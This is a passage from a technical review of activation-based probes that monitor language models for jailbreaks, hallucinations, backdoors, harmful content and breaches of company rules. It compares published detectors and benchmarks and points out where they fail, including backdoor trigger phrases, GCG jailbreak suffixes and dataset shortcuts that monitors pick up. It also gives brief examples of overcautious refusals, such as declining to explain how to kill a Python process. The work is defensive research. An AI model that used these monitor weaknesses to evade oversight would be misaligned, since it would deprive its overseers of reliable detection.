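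The detector uses one of two features, both taken from the last token of the input. The first is the strength of neuron activity, meaning the activation values. The second is the breadth of that activity, meaning the number of values above a fixed cut-off, which was 0.2 for two of the four models and lower for the others. Breadth discards nearly all the information in an activation because it reduces thousands of values to one count.

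Zhou and colleagues chose the layers automatically. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. For each part, they averaged the feature vectors of normal training inputs and those of abnormal ones, then kept the parts where the two averages had the lowest cosine similarity. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so keeping half of the attention parts and half of the feed-forward parts leaves 32 counts per input, which a five-layer neural network uses to classify the input. The procedure is the same for all three targets, but the selected layers and the network's weights differ.

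The paper gives average accuracies of 97.43% for jailbreaks, 82.69% for hallucinations and 91.96% for backdoors. The figures for jailbreaks and backdoors are those of the breadth version with half of the parts, and the hallucination figure presumably is too. The strength version did better on all three targets with only a quarter of the parts:

| Target | Reported average | Strength version, range over four models | Accuracy of calling every input abnormal |
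|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 97.43% | 99.0% to 99.7% | 80% |
| Hallucinations | 82.69% | 88.2% to 91.9% | 50% |
| Backdoors | 91.96% | 99.3% to 100% | 50% |

The last column differs because the jailbreak test contains 400 attacks and 100 normal queries, while the other two tests are balanced. The detector didn't score well just by labelling most queries as attacks, since the breadth version also classified about 98% of the normal queries correctly. But a given accuracy is weaker evidence of a good detector on the jailbreak test than on the other two.

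The choice of model mattered most for backdoors. On these, the breadth version averaged 99.9% on Llama-2-7B but 80.6% on Gemma-7B, while its jailbreak averages ranged only from 95.3% to 98.9% across models. The strength version removed most of this variation, so the weak backdoor results came from the breadth feature rather than from a missing signal in the activations.

The datasets also differ in ways that make jailbreaks and backdoors easier to detect. In the jailbreak test, all normal queries come from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of ordinary instructions, while the attacks come from four other sources. One attack method, GCG, appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and another wraps the request in what Zhou and colleagues call a complex but fixed template. A classifier can therefore separate the two groups by form without recognising harm. The labels also depend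 only on the query, so an attack counts as abnormal even if the model would have refused it.

The backdoor test is even easier to solve from the wording of the inputs alone. Every abnormal input, in both the training and test data, contains either "BadMagic" or "Discussing OpenAI", so a text search for these phrases would find them all. The results show that the trigger can be detected in the activations, but not that the detector would find a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

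The hallucination data offer fewer such shortcuts, because Zhou and colleagues appended both a correct and a false answer to each question, so both classes contain the same questions. Accuracy still varied widely between datasets. On Llama-2-7B, the breadth version scored 50.8% on TruthfulQA, which is chance, 92.8% on HaluEval-QA and 99.5% on the Drowzee dataset. The last two supply a passage of relevant knowledge with each question, so a false answer contradicts text that the model has just processed. TruthfulQA supplies no passage, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is about 49 percentage points, more than three times the gap between the averages for jailbreaks and hallucinations.

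### Adding the question to the text

An ordinary probe must learn its whole target from labels. Tillman and Mossing (2025), both at OpenAI, tested an alternative in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They followed the monitored text with a question, such as whether it contains violence, and an instruction to answer yes or no. They ran this longer prompt through a version of GPT-4o and trained a linear probe on the activation at its last token, at 75% of the model's depth.

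The question changes what the activation contains, because the model has to combine information about violence from the whole text at the position where it predicts "Yes" or "No" as the next token. The probe then only has to learn how the activation represents the answer. The wording of the question partly defines the target, and the labels correct and refine that definition. The same is true of Wu and Wei's policy dataset, where the clause is part of the text and a single probe can cover many clauses.

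Tillman and Mossing tested four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting wrong answers to trivia questions from the SimpleQA dataset, and telling positive from negative film reviews. Experts labelled the 2,610 passages for the harassment and violence tasks by hand. For the trivia task, GPT-4o answered each question five times, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time.

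The prompted probe generally needed the fewest labels. It did better than the same probe without a question, especially with few training examples. With enough labels, even the ordinary probe could do better than GPT-4o's yes-or-no answer. Adding that answer as an input to the prompted probe did not substantially improve its performance.

GPT-4o's own answer was a strong baseline for the moderation tasks, but all the probes substantially outperformed it at detecting wrong SimpleQA answers. This suggests a real difference between the targets. A model can usually recognize violence in a text, but a model that gave a wrong date may not be able to correct itself when asked. The data exaggerates the difference, though, because SimpleQA's questions were selected to be hard for GPT-4o. Keeping only consistent answers probably also makes the probe's task easier, as in Obeso and colleagues' trivia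 test.

The best method also depended on the target. One alternative used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation with a few active features from a large set, and took each feature's maximum over all tokens. With plenty of labels, this performed about as well as the prompted probe, but on film reviews with few labels it did worse than probes on the last token. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token already contains most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise.

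The extra question adds computation, because the model must process the text again. Placing the question after the text reduces this when there are several targets, because the model can process the text once and reuse the result. With a 500-token text and ten targets, each with a 30-token question, the model processes 800 tokens this way, compared with 5,300 if the questions come first. An ordinary probe needs no extra tokens. Tillman and Mossing also mention that a smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on the moderation tasks, but they give no figures.

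### One probe for harm and hallucination

Researchers at Ant Group combined both targets in one probe. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a small attention network that uses activations from three layers and gives every token ten scores. Eight concern the type of request, one the safety of the response and one the risk of hallucination. To train on labels for whole responses, the researchers used the same weighting rule for safety and hallucination:

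loss = sum over tokens t of aₜ · CE(y, pₜ), where aₜ is proportional to exp(β · pₜ / T)

pₜ is the token's score, y is the label of the whole response and T is a constant. The factor β is close to 0 when all scores are similar, which gives every token the same weight. It rises to at most 1 as the scores spread out, which gives high-scoring tokens more weight. In an acceptable response, these tokens are the likely false alarms, so training pushes their scores down. In a harmful or hallucinated response, the harmless opening gets less weight, so training pushes its scores up less.

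The three groups of outputs share most of the network's weights, and training emphasizes whichever target currently has the larger loss, so a difficult target can leave less capacity for an easy one. Finding out whether sharing helps or hurts would require training separate probes on the same data.

For response safety, the researchers compared this rule with equal weights for all tokens, using the same model, training data and network. The rule raised average F1 over eight benchmarks from 0.854 to 0.873. F1 varied much more between benchmarks, from 0.80 on WildGuard to 0.93 on PKU-SafeRLHF. For hallucination, the researchers compared the probe with other detectors, including Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and described the results as competitive. These comparisons rank methods within each target but don't show which target is harder.

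### Is harm easier to detect than error?

Zhou and colleagues' averages suggest that harm is easier to detect than factual error. A plausible reason is that a model can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from the request itself, but needs to have learned the true birth date to recognise a false one. Harm is less obvious in the borderline requests about cyberattacks, however, and an error is easy to find when an answer contradicts the passage above it.

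Results vary so much within each target that the averages are hard to interpret. *Safety Beyond the Interface* reports that one probe design on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, 84% on AEGIS 2.0 and 83% on BeaverTails, all datasets of harmful content. Error detection varies just as much. Li and colleagues tested detectors on tasks ranging from trivia to computer code and calls to software tools, and found that their effectiveness depended on both the task and the model. A researcher who chose one dataset for each target could therefore make either harm or error look easier to detect.

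A probe can also learn to recognise the dataset instead of the target. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests for this by checking whether probes trained to detect harmful prompts also separate two collections of harmless prompts. An early-layer probe separated the two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.866, but harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark with an AUC of only 0.643, so it responded mainly to the source or topic of the text. A middle-layer probe detected harm much better, with an AUC of 0.933, but still separated the two harmless collections with an AUC of 0.792. If the harmful and harmless examples in a test come from different collections, as in Zhou and colleagues' jailbreak data, part of the score may therefore reflect differences between the collections.

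### What a fair comparison would hold constant

Wu and Wei's six datasets come closest to a fair comparison, because the examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that determine the label. In one truth pair, the statements differ only in whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. In one harm pair, the requests are for a printer that can produce passable banknotes and one that can produce stage money. The jailbreak dataset puts both requests of a harm pair inside the same jailbreak template, so a probe can't infer the label from the template. This removes the shortcut in Zhou and colleagues' data. On several public safety datasets, by contrast, Wu and Wei found that probes were close to their best performance after 32 training examples.

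The number of labels has to match as well. Wu and Wei measured probe error as E = 1 − AUC and fitted this formula:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), with E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels, and 0.5 is the error of guessing. For a probe that separates true from false statements in the Qwen2.5 models using every layer and token, the fitted values are A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUC of about 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 100,000. The fit is approximate, with a typical deviation of 0.03, but the difference between these two AUCs is far larger. A truth probe with 1,000 labels would therefore look much worse than a harm probe with 100,000 even if the two targets were equally difficult.

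Doubling the number of parameters cut the remaining error on the truth target by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% in Ministral-3. Each of the six targets also has its own A and α, so their ranking on one model may not hold for a larger one.

Differences in label quality also limit comparisons between targets. If 10% of the test labels in each class were wrong at random, a detector that separates the true classes perfectly would have a measured AUC of only 0.90. With 2% wrong labels, its measured AUC would be 0.98. A difference of 0.08 between two targets could therefore come entirely from label errors.

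Even with matched pairs, the texts for the two targets differ in content, since a sentence about military service has little in common with a request about banknotes. The strictest comparison would label the same texts for both targets. These could be a shop chatbot's statements, where company policy forbids half of the true ones and half of the false ones. Two probes of the same design would then process identical activations, with the same number of labels, and differ only in which label they learned. None of the studies above tested error and harm this way.

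## Benchmark tests on harmful content

Most of the evidence on how well probes detect harm comes from public benchmarks. These have no labels for factual error, so they can't show whether harm or factual error is easier to detect, but they do let researchers compare probes with guard models, the usual tool for moderation. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe, typically by generating a short verdict. It runs separately from the model it monitors, so the operator pays to run a second model.

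### How researchers build a harm benchmark

The first step in building a benchmark is to list hazard categories. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used 13 categories for *WildGuard*, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. They generated harmful prompts for the categories, along with harmless prompts that look dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects. They also rewrote prompts of both kinds as jailbreaks, using two to seven tactics from real conversations for each. Several language models then responded to the prompts, with an added instruction to comply or to refuse.

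GPT-4 labelled these answers for the training set, which has 86,759 items in all. Three people labelled each of the 1,725 exchanges in the test set, and the majority label was used. The researchers then inspected the cases where GPT-4 disagreed with the majority.

In BeaverTails, people wrote the prompts and a small model, Alpaca-7B, answered them. In Aegis 2.0, Mistral-7B wrote the responses and a jury of language models labelled them. A probe tested on these datasets therefore processes text that another model wrote, while a deployed probe monitors its own model's output. Obeso and colleagues found that this difference reduced accuracy only slightly in error detection. *Kelp* (2025) avoids this difference by labelling each tested model's own responses in its benchmark.

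### Harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals

An exchange can have three separate labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. The first row of this table adapts an example from Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson (2026), in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, and the last one comes from Rao and colleagues:

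| Exchange | Harmful request | Harmful response | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks how to treat an infant's fever, and the model recommends a double dose of adult aspirin and an ice bath | No | Yes | No |
| A user asks how to build a bomb, and the model declines | Yes | No | Yes |
| A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, and the model declines to help with violence | No | No | Yes |

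The aspirin answer shows why a probe that monitors generations needs labels for responses. A probe trained to detect harmful requests would miss the dangerous advice, because the parent's question is harmless. It would also flag the exchange about the bomb, although the model wrote nothing harmful. Request labels are still useful for a probe that runs before generation to stop an attack early.

WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. The refusal label can't replace either of the others, because a model may begin with an apology and then give the requested instructions anyway. *CourtGuard* (2026) identifies such answers as one source of conflicting verdicts when researchers reduce the three labels to a single judgement of safe or unsafe.

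Activations also represent harm and refusal partly separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's text with those at the last of the fixed tokens that the chat software adds after it. Harmful requests that the model accepted had activations similar to those of refused harmful requests at the first position, but similar to those of accepted harmless requests at the second. A probe on the final input token, trained only on refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, could therefore learn to predict refusal instead of harm, which would make it least reliable on successful jailbreaks.

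Including the prompt can help a detector judge the response, but the detector may also learn to flag harmful requests regardless of the response. Akrout and colleagues adapted a hallucination detector to unsafe content. Their detector uses embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes for the text) instead of the generating model's activations. With embeddings from Llama-3, adding the prompt raised F1 on Aegis 2.0 from 72.8% to 77.0% for responses of at least 150 tokens. Some of this gain may come from recognising harmful requests, since they tend to get harmful answers. Rao and colleagues reduced the correlation between harmful requests and harmful answers in their data by pairing prompts with both a refusal and a compliant answer.

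### Selecting activations from every layer

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, built a detector called SIREN that combines information from all layers of an unmodified language model. For each layer, it averages the vectors of all tokens into one vector for the whole text. The researchers then train a linear probe on this average, with a penalty on large weights:

loss = average cross-entropy + λ · (sum of the absolute weights)

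The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the weights of uninformative dimensions towards zero. Jiao and colleagues rank the dimensions by absolute weight and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total. They call these dimensions safety neurons. In Llama-3.2-1B, a 60% share keeps 571 of 32,706 dimensions, and a 90% share keeps 4,214.

Each layer l also gets a weight based on its probe's F1 on validation data, fₗ:

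αₗ = (fₗ − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

If three layers had F1 scores of 70%, 75% and 79%, their weights would be 0, 0.56 and 1, so the worst layer would have no effect. SIREN multiplies the selected values by their layer's weight, joins them into one long vector and passes it to a neural network with two or three hidden layers. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has 14 million trainable parameters, and training took six hours on an A100 GPU.

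The training data came from seven benchmarks and contained 236,528 examples. Some benchmarks label prompts and others label responses, but SIREN learns a single distinction between safe and harmful text. The comparison guards, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, are fine-tuned versions of the same models that supply SIREN's activations. The results for Qwen3-4B are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for harmful text and the F1 for safe text:

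| Benchmark | SIREN on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard-4B |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.2% | 78.3% |
| Aegis | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 83.4% | 82.5% |
| WildGuard | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| SafeRLHF | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| BeaverTails | 84.3% | 80.1% |
| Average | 86.7% | 83.4% |

SIREN also had the higher average on the other three models: 85.6% against 81.7% on Qwen3-0.6B, 85.7% against 70.7% on Llama-3.2-1B, and 86.3% against 77.0% on Llama-3.1-8B.

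More than half of SIREN's lead on Qwen3-4B comes from one benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, without which the average lead falls from 3.3 points to 1.7. SIREN was trained on examples from all seven benchmarks, while Jiao and colleagues used the guards as released, so SIREN had a better chance to learn what each benchmark counts as harmful. This advantage may also explain why its precision and recall were well balanced on every benchmark. Jiao and colleagues suggest instead that language models contain a universal concept of harm, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

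The researchers also tested SIREN on partly generated text, without retraining it. They used Think, a set of reasoning traces and answers that Qwen (2025), Alibaba's language-model team, created to evaluate its guards. Annotators had marked the passage where each unsafe trace becomes harmful. SIREN averaged the activations of all tokens generated so far and flagged the text if its score exceeded 0.5. It had caught more unsafe traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard built to check text as it is generated, by the end of the harmful passage and at each of four later points, up to 256 tokens on.

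This result covers only the true-positive rate, because the streaming test contained only unsafe traces. A detector that flagged every trace at the first token would have scored 100%. Think is also closer to SIREN's training data than a wholly new benchmark would be, because its prompts come from the test portion of BeaverTails and SIREN trained on the other portion.

Jiao and colleagues also estimate that a guard uses about four times as much computation as SIREN, because the guard generates a four-token verdict while SIREN needs a single pass. That estimate is too high because their formula treats each pass as processing only one token, although the first pass has to process the whole input, which they set at 128 tokens. With those tokens included, a guard of the same size needs only about 2% more computation than SIREN. SIREN saves much more when it uses activations from the model that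 is already writing the answer.

### From simple pooling to self-attention

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026), the detector also uses every layer, but it learns how to weight tokens and layers instead of selecting dimensions beforehand. (BERTology is the study of what the layers of language models represent, named after the early model BERT.) The detector first summarises all tokens within each layer as one vector. It then combines these layer summaries into a single vector, which a linear classifier scores. Meyoyan and Del Corro used the same method for both steps and compared three versions:

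- Direct pooling takes the average or the maximum of each dimension. Only the final classifier has trainable weights, about 3,000 of them.
- Scoring attention computes an attention-weighted average, but the score of each vector, w · xᵢ, first passes through the tanh function. With a separate w for each layer and one for combining the layers, this takes about 100,000 parameters.
- Multi-head self-attention first compares the vectors with one another, so that each can take in information from the rest, and then pools the results. To save computation, it does the comparison on vectors of 96 numbers instead of 3,072. It has about 35 million parameters.

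The tanh function keeps every attention score between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. In a 100-token prompt, a single token can get at most 7% of the weight. This limit may suit harm that extends over a whole prompt, but it would dilute the signal from a two-digit error in a date. Obeso and colleagues used the maximum for such errors.

Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on Llama-3.2-3B and measured time and memory on 2,000 ToxicChat prompts, processed one at a time. In the table, the time and memory for the two separate classifiers include those of the main model, which runs after them. T5 is an older language model, here fine-tuned on ToxicChat.

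| Detector | Parameters | F1, ToxicChat | F1, WildGuard | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5% | 82.8% | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Scoring attention | 100,000 | 80.5% | 86.0% | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5% | 88.6% | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5 | 780 million | 82.2% | – | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
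| WildGuard guard model | 7 billion | 70.8% | 88.9% | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |

The self-attention probe nearly matched the WildGuard model on WildGuard's own test set, using a third of the memory and less than half the time. Its accuracy on ToxicChat was 96.1%. The three versions ranked in the same order on two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the self-attention probe reached F1 scores of 86.2% and 83.8% on ToxicChat.

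The timings cover only the prompt and one output token. In a 500-token answer, users would hardly notice either the 14 milliseconds that self-attention adds or the 74 milliseconds for the WildGuard model. An operator could also run WildGuard in parallel with the main model to hide some of the delay. The memory saving doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

All of these scores measure how well probes detect harmful requests before generation starts, so they are not direct evidence of how well probes detect harmful responses. Detecting harmful responses appears to be harder. On the same test set, the WildGuard model's F1 was 88.9% for requests and 75.4% for responses, while GPT-4's was 87.9% for requests and 77.3% for responses.

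### Layers, classifiers and labels

Obeso and colleagues' linear error probe scores each token from one layer, whereas both detectors summarise the whole text, use every layer and have far more parameters. The detectors' advantages over guard models also depend on their training labels.

The best evidence for using more layers comes from Jiao and colleagues. On Qwen3-4B, linear probes on single layers peaked at an average F1 of about 79%, in the middle of the model, while SIREN, which combines layers, reached 86.7%. But SIREN also replaces the linear classifier with a neural network, and no experiment combined layers without the network, so the gain of about eight points can't be attributed to either change alone. Weighting the layers by quality instead of equally added 1.3 points on each of two smaller models, with the largest improvement again on OpenAI Moderation.

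Meyoyan and Del Corro isolate the effect of the classifier better, because their three versions use the same layers and labels. Replacing direct pooling with scoring attention raised F1 by 7.0 points on ToxicChat and 3.1 on WildGuard, and self-attention added another 4.0 and 2.6. The gains came from learning which tokens and layers matter and how they relate. Size alone doesn't explain them, because F1 on ToxicChat stayed between 82.8% and 84.5%, with no upward trend, as the self-attention probe was varied from 18 million to 283 million parameters.

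The source of the training labels clearly mattered, though neither study varied the number of labels. The self-attention probe scored 84.5% on ToxicChat after training on about 5,000 ToxicChat examples, but only 72.9% after training on WildGuard's much larger dataset. Its lead over the WildGuard model, which wasn't trained on ToxicChat either, shrank from 13.7 points to 2.1. The drop reflects differences between the two datasets in both the kinds of prompts and the definition of harm.

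SIREN's lead over Qwen3Guard can't come from having more labels, since Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples. Labels from the right benchmarks weren't enough to produce the lead either, since single-layer probes trained on them scored about four points below Qwen3Guard-4B. A fairer comparison would fine-tune the guard on SIREN's training data. Jiao and colleagues did something close to this by training SIREN on the guards' activations, which raised the average F1 from 77.0% to 87.1% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 83.4% to 87.6% for Qwen3Guard-4B. The guards' activations therefore contained more information about the benchmark labels than their verdicts did.

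### Disagreement over what counts as harm

Annotators agree less about harm than about refusal. The usual measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.50 corresponds to agreement on 75% of cases. Rao and colleagues report 0.55 for harmful requests, 0.50 for harmful responses and 0.72 for refusals. Annotators in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reached 0.89 on a simpler choice between refusing and complying. Automated judges also disagree about harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports kappas between 0.47 and 0.66 for pairs of judges.

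GPT-4's labels for harmful responses matched the majority of human annotators on 82% of 500 audited training items. This is close to the 84% Obeso and colleagues found for entity labels, so harm labels aren't necessarily noisier than factual ones.

Benchmarks also draw the line in different places. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose status depends on context or policy. To create training labels for it, Qwen trained models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and marked the texts on which they disagreed. An operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the choice changes the F1 of Qwen3Guard-4B considerably:

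| Prompt benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.8% | 76.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3% | 80.7% |
| ToxicChat | 69.5% | 82.8% |

The model and its verdicts are the same in both columns. The differences of 12 to 15 points are several times as large as SIREN's average lead over the same guard. Qwen's headline averages use the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator can choose that mode only by knowing which definition applies. On English response benchmarks, the two modes never differed by more than 5.3 points. Qwen attributes the differences to benchmark designers, some of whom want to block borderline prompts while others accept them because the model may still answer safely.

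A guard's definition of harmful content can also omit a category. Qwen's largest guard scored 88.6% in strict mode on Qwen's own Chinese test of politically sensitive prompts, while no other developer's guard scored above 48.3%. A company with different rules on political speech would learn little from either score.

The scores also depend on an unusually high share of harmful cases. Of the 17,821 prompts that Rao and colleagues paired with a refusal and a compliant answer for training, 59% are harmful. In Qwen's political test, exactly half of the responses are harmful. Even in ToxicChat, which consists of prompts from real users, 11% to 14% of the test prompts are toxic, judging by the self-attention probe's accuracy and F1. Harmful cases are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so the same error rates would give much lower precision there. To estimate that precision, an operator would need the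 true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, which neither Jiao and colleagues nor Meyoyan and Del Corro report.

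## Tests on organisations' rules and on law

Many companies can share one detector of harmful content because their lists of hazards overlap, but the rules they write for their own chatbots overlap much less. One shop may forbid its chatbot from offering discounts, while another allows up to 15% for customers who ask and a third requires a link to a survey at the end of every conversation. A detector trained on one shop's rules is of little use to the others. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, argue that such rules also change faster than developers can retrain a guard model.

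Examples of breaches are also scarce. Researchers who study harm can train probes on public datasets such as WildGuard, but no such dataset exists for a rule that an organisation has just written. If the chatbot mostly follows the rule, real breaches accumulate slowly, so the developer has to invent examples or use a method that needs few.

Some breaches also look nothing like harmful content. A chatbot breaks the survey rule by leaving something out, so taking the highest token score won't find the breach, because no token contains it. Refusing is usually the safe response to a harmful request, but refusing a customer a discount that company policy entitles them to is a breach.

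### A benchmark of written rules

Most of the evidence on organisations' rules comes from DynaBench, a benchmark presented in *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025). Its test set has 543 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with a policy, or list of rules. The policies have 1 to 91 rules, with a median of 10, and a conversation counts as a breach if the chatbot violates any of them. Example rules include a ban on discussing religion, a 60-day limit on returns, and an instruction to call the sales department if a customer's budget exceeds $90,000. Some policies forbid language that most harm detectors would accept, and others allow language they might flag, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting.

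For each test conversation, the researchers chose a type of business risk and a type of difficulty, such as counting or combining information from several turns. They wrote a short description of how the chatbot follows or breaks the policy and used language models to help write the conversation. A separate training set covers 40,000 policies built from about 5,000 rules, none of which appear in the test. GPT-4o labelled the training conversations one rule at a time, because language models judge a single rule more reliably than a long list.

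Human annotators agreed with the labels on 92.6% of 743 training conversations (kappa 0.85), which were chosen to be harder than average. In WildGuard, the kappa between annotators for harmful responses was only 0.50. A written rule probably leaves less room for disagreement than a general definition of harm. But Hoover and colleagues had also removed ambiguous rules, and their kappa compares people with the labels, not with one another. They checked only 25 of the test conversations, and the annotators agreed with the label on 24.

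### Measuring the distance from compliant exchanges

Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, deal with the scarcity of breaches by modelling compliant exchanges and measuring how far a new exchange departs from them. Their method uses x, the activation of the exchange's last token at one layer, and has three steps:

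1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations of compliant examples. The matrix records how much the activations vary in each direction.
2. Compute y = W(x − μ), where the matrix W satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. Subtracting μ centres the compliant activations on zero, and W rescales them so that their variance is 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening.
3. Take the length of y as the score and raise a flag if it exceeds a threshold.

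Suppose that activations have only two dimensions and that compliant examples have mean 0, variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5, and W divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at distance 2 from the mean before whitening, but W maps the first to (1, 0), which scores 1, and the second to (0, 4), which scores 4. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common among compliant exchanges, but the second is four standard deviations away.

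Unlike a linear probe, whitening scores opposite directions the same, so (−2, 0) also scores 1, and it needs no examples of breaches to compute μ and W. But it measures how unusual an exchange is, so a compliant exchange on an unfamiliar subject can also score high.

Rachmil and colleagues keep only the 15 directions in which compliant activations vary most. They have to drop some directions, because a few dozen examples can't determine how activations of several thousand numbers vary in every direction. But the method then misses any breach that stands out only in the dropped directions. In the two-dimensional example, keeping only the first direction would lower the score of (0, 2) from 4 to 0.

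Reducing the number of directions seems to improve detection. With all directions included, the score is the Mahalanobis distance, an older measure of how unusual a point is. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, Rachmil and colleagues report an F1 of 67.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 82.2% for whitening with fewer directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, F1 stayed between 72.4% and 76.7% as they varied the number of directions from 10 to 50.

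The researchers applied the method separately to 12 categories of rules, with 100 calibration examples for each. GPT-4o wrote each example from a single rule, producing a user's prompt, a compliant answer and a non-compliant answer. The researchers used the compliant answers in 80% of the examples to calculate μ and W. They used both kinds of answer in the remaining 20% to choose the layer and the threshold, which maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Rachmil and colleagues call the method training-free because it involves no gradient-based optimisation, but it still needs some labelled breaches to set the threshold.

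### Results on DynaBench

Rachmil and colleagues tested whitening on five models and compared it with linear probes, prompted classifiers and guard models:

| Detector | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0% |
| Whitening | Qwen3-8B | 78.4% |
| Whitening | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6% |
| Whitening | Gemma-2-9B | 75.2% |
| Whitening | Mistral-7B | 66.8% |
| One linear probe for all categories | Qwen3-8B | 63.8% |
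| One linear probe per category | Qwen3-8B | 44.7% |
| Fine-tuned guard | DynaGuard-8B | 73.1% |
| Prompted classifier | GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% |
| Prompted classifier | Qwen3-8B | 60.7% |
| General guard | LlamaGuard-3 | 20.9% |

The last figure is probably a copying error. Rachmil and colleagues took the guards' scores from the DynaBench paper, where Hoover and colleagues give 13.1% for LlamaGuard-3 and 20.9% for WildGuard. Both scores are very low, although LlamaGuard-3 reached 84.2% on HarmBench, a test of harmful content. LlamaGuard-3 was trained on a fixed list of hazards, so the researchers had to present the whole policy as one extra hazard.

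The 86.0% is the best of five results on the test set, so it probably overstates what an organisation would get from a model chosen in advance. The fairest comparison with the linear probes is on Qwen3-8B, where whitening scored 78.4%. Whitening led DynaGuard-8B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, by 5.3 points. Part of that lead may come from the calibration examples, which GPT-4o appears to have written from the benchmark's own rules. DynaGuard was trained on other rules and received the test rules only in its input. The advantage is realistic, because a company knows its own rules, but it means that the comparison reflects differences in data as well as in method.

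Whitening DynaGuard's own activations also raised F1, from 73.1% to 80.6% for DynaGuard-8B and from 65.2% to 77.6% for the smallest version, which has 1.7 billion parameters. Jiao and colleagues found a similar gain when they trained SIREN on the activations of guard models. Whitening scored only 2.2 points lower on the original Qwen3-8B than on DynaGuard-8B, so fine-tuning added little to the activations.

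F1 should also be compared with the score from flagging every conversation. The error rates that Rachmil and colleagues report for each category imply that roughly 45% of the test conversations are breaches, so flagging every one would give a precision of 45%, a true-positive rate of 100% and an F1 of about 62%. The linear probe for all categories was hardly better than this baseline, and the per-category probes were worse.

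Some of the remaining errors may be due to wrong labels. In an example from Rachmil and colleagues, a landscaping firm quotes $10,005 and the customer asks to pay $8,504. Under its policy, the chatbot should grant discounts of up to 15% on request and deny larger ones. The chatbot refuses, and its refusal is labelled a breach. But the customer asked for $1,501 off and 15% of the price is $1,500.75, so the refusal was correct under the rule as written.

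DynaBench supplies finished conversations without the activations of the models that wrote them, so the researchers ran the text through a second model and used its activations. The results show that a model's activations can distinguish compliant from non-compliant text when it processes a conversation, but not that the original model's activations did so while it was generating the answer.

Whitening takes 0.03 to 0.05 seconds per conversation if the activations of the model that wrote the text are available, and 0.92 to 0.98 seconds if a second model has to process the text. The DynaBench accuracy figures apply to the slower arrangement. GPT-4o-mini took 1.47 seconds per conversation and DynaGuard-8B took 2.71.

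### Why the linear probes did badly

Rachmil and colleagues attribute the linear probes' low scores to a lack of labelled breaches. A per-category probe had about 80 training examples and several thousand weights to learn. Many sets of weights can separate so few examples perfectly, but most will fail on new data. The probe for all categories had twelve times as many examples and scored 19 points higher, which fits this explanation.

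Whitening worked best with a separate transform for each of four broad subject groups, which gave an F1 of 0.82. Using the original 12 categories gave 0.75, and a single transform for all rules gave 0.67. A mean and a covariance matrix describe exchanges poorly when their subjects have little in common, but each group also needs enough examples to estimate them.

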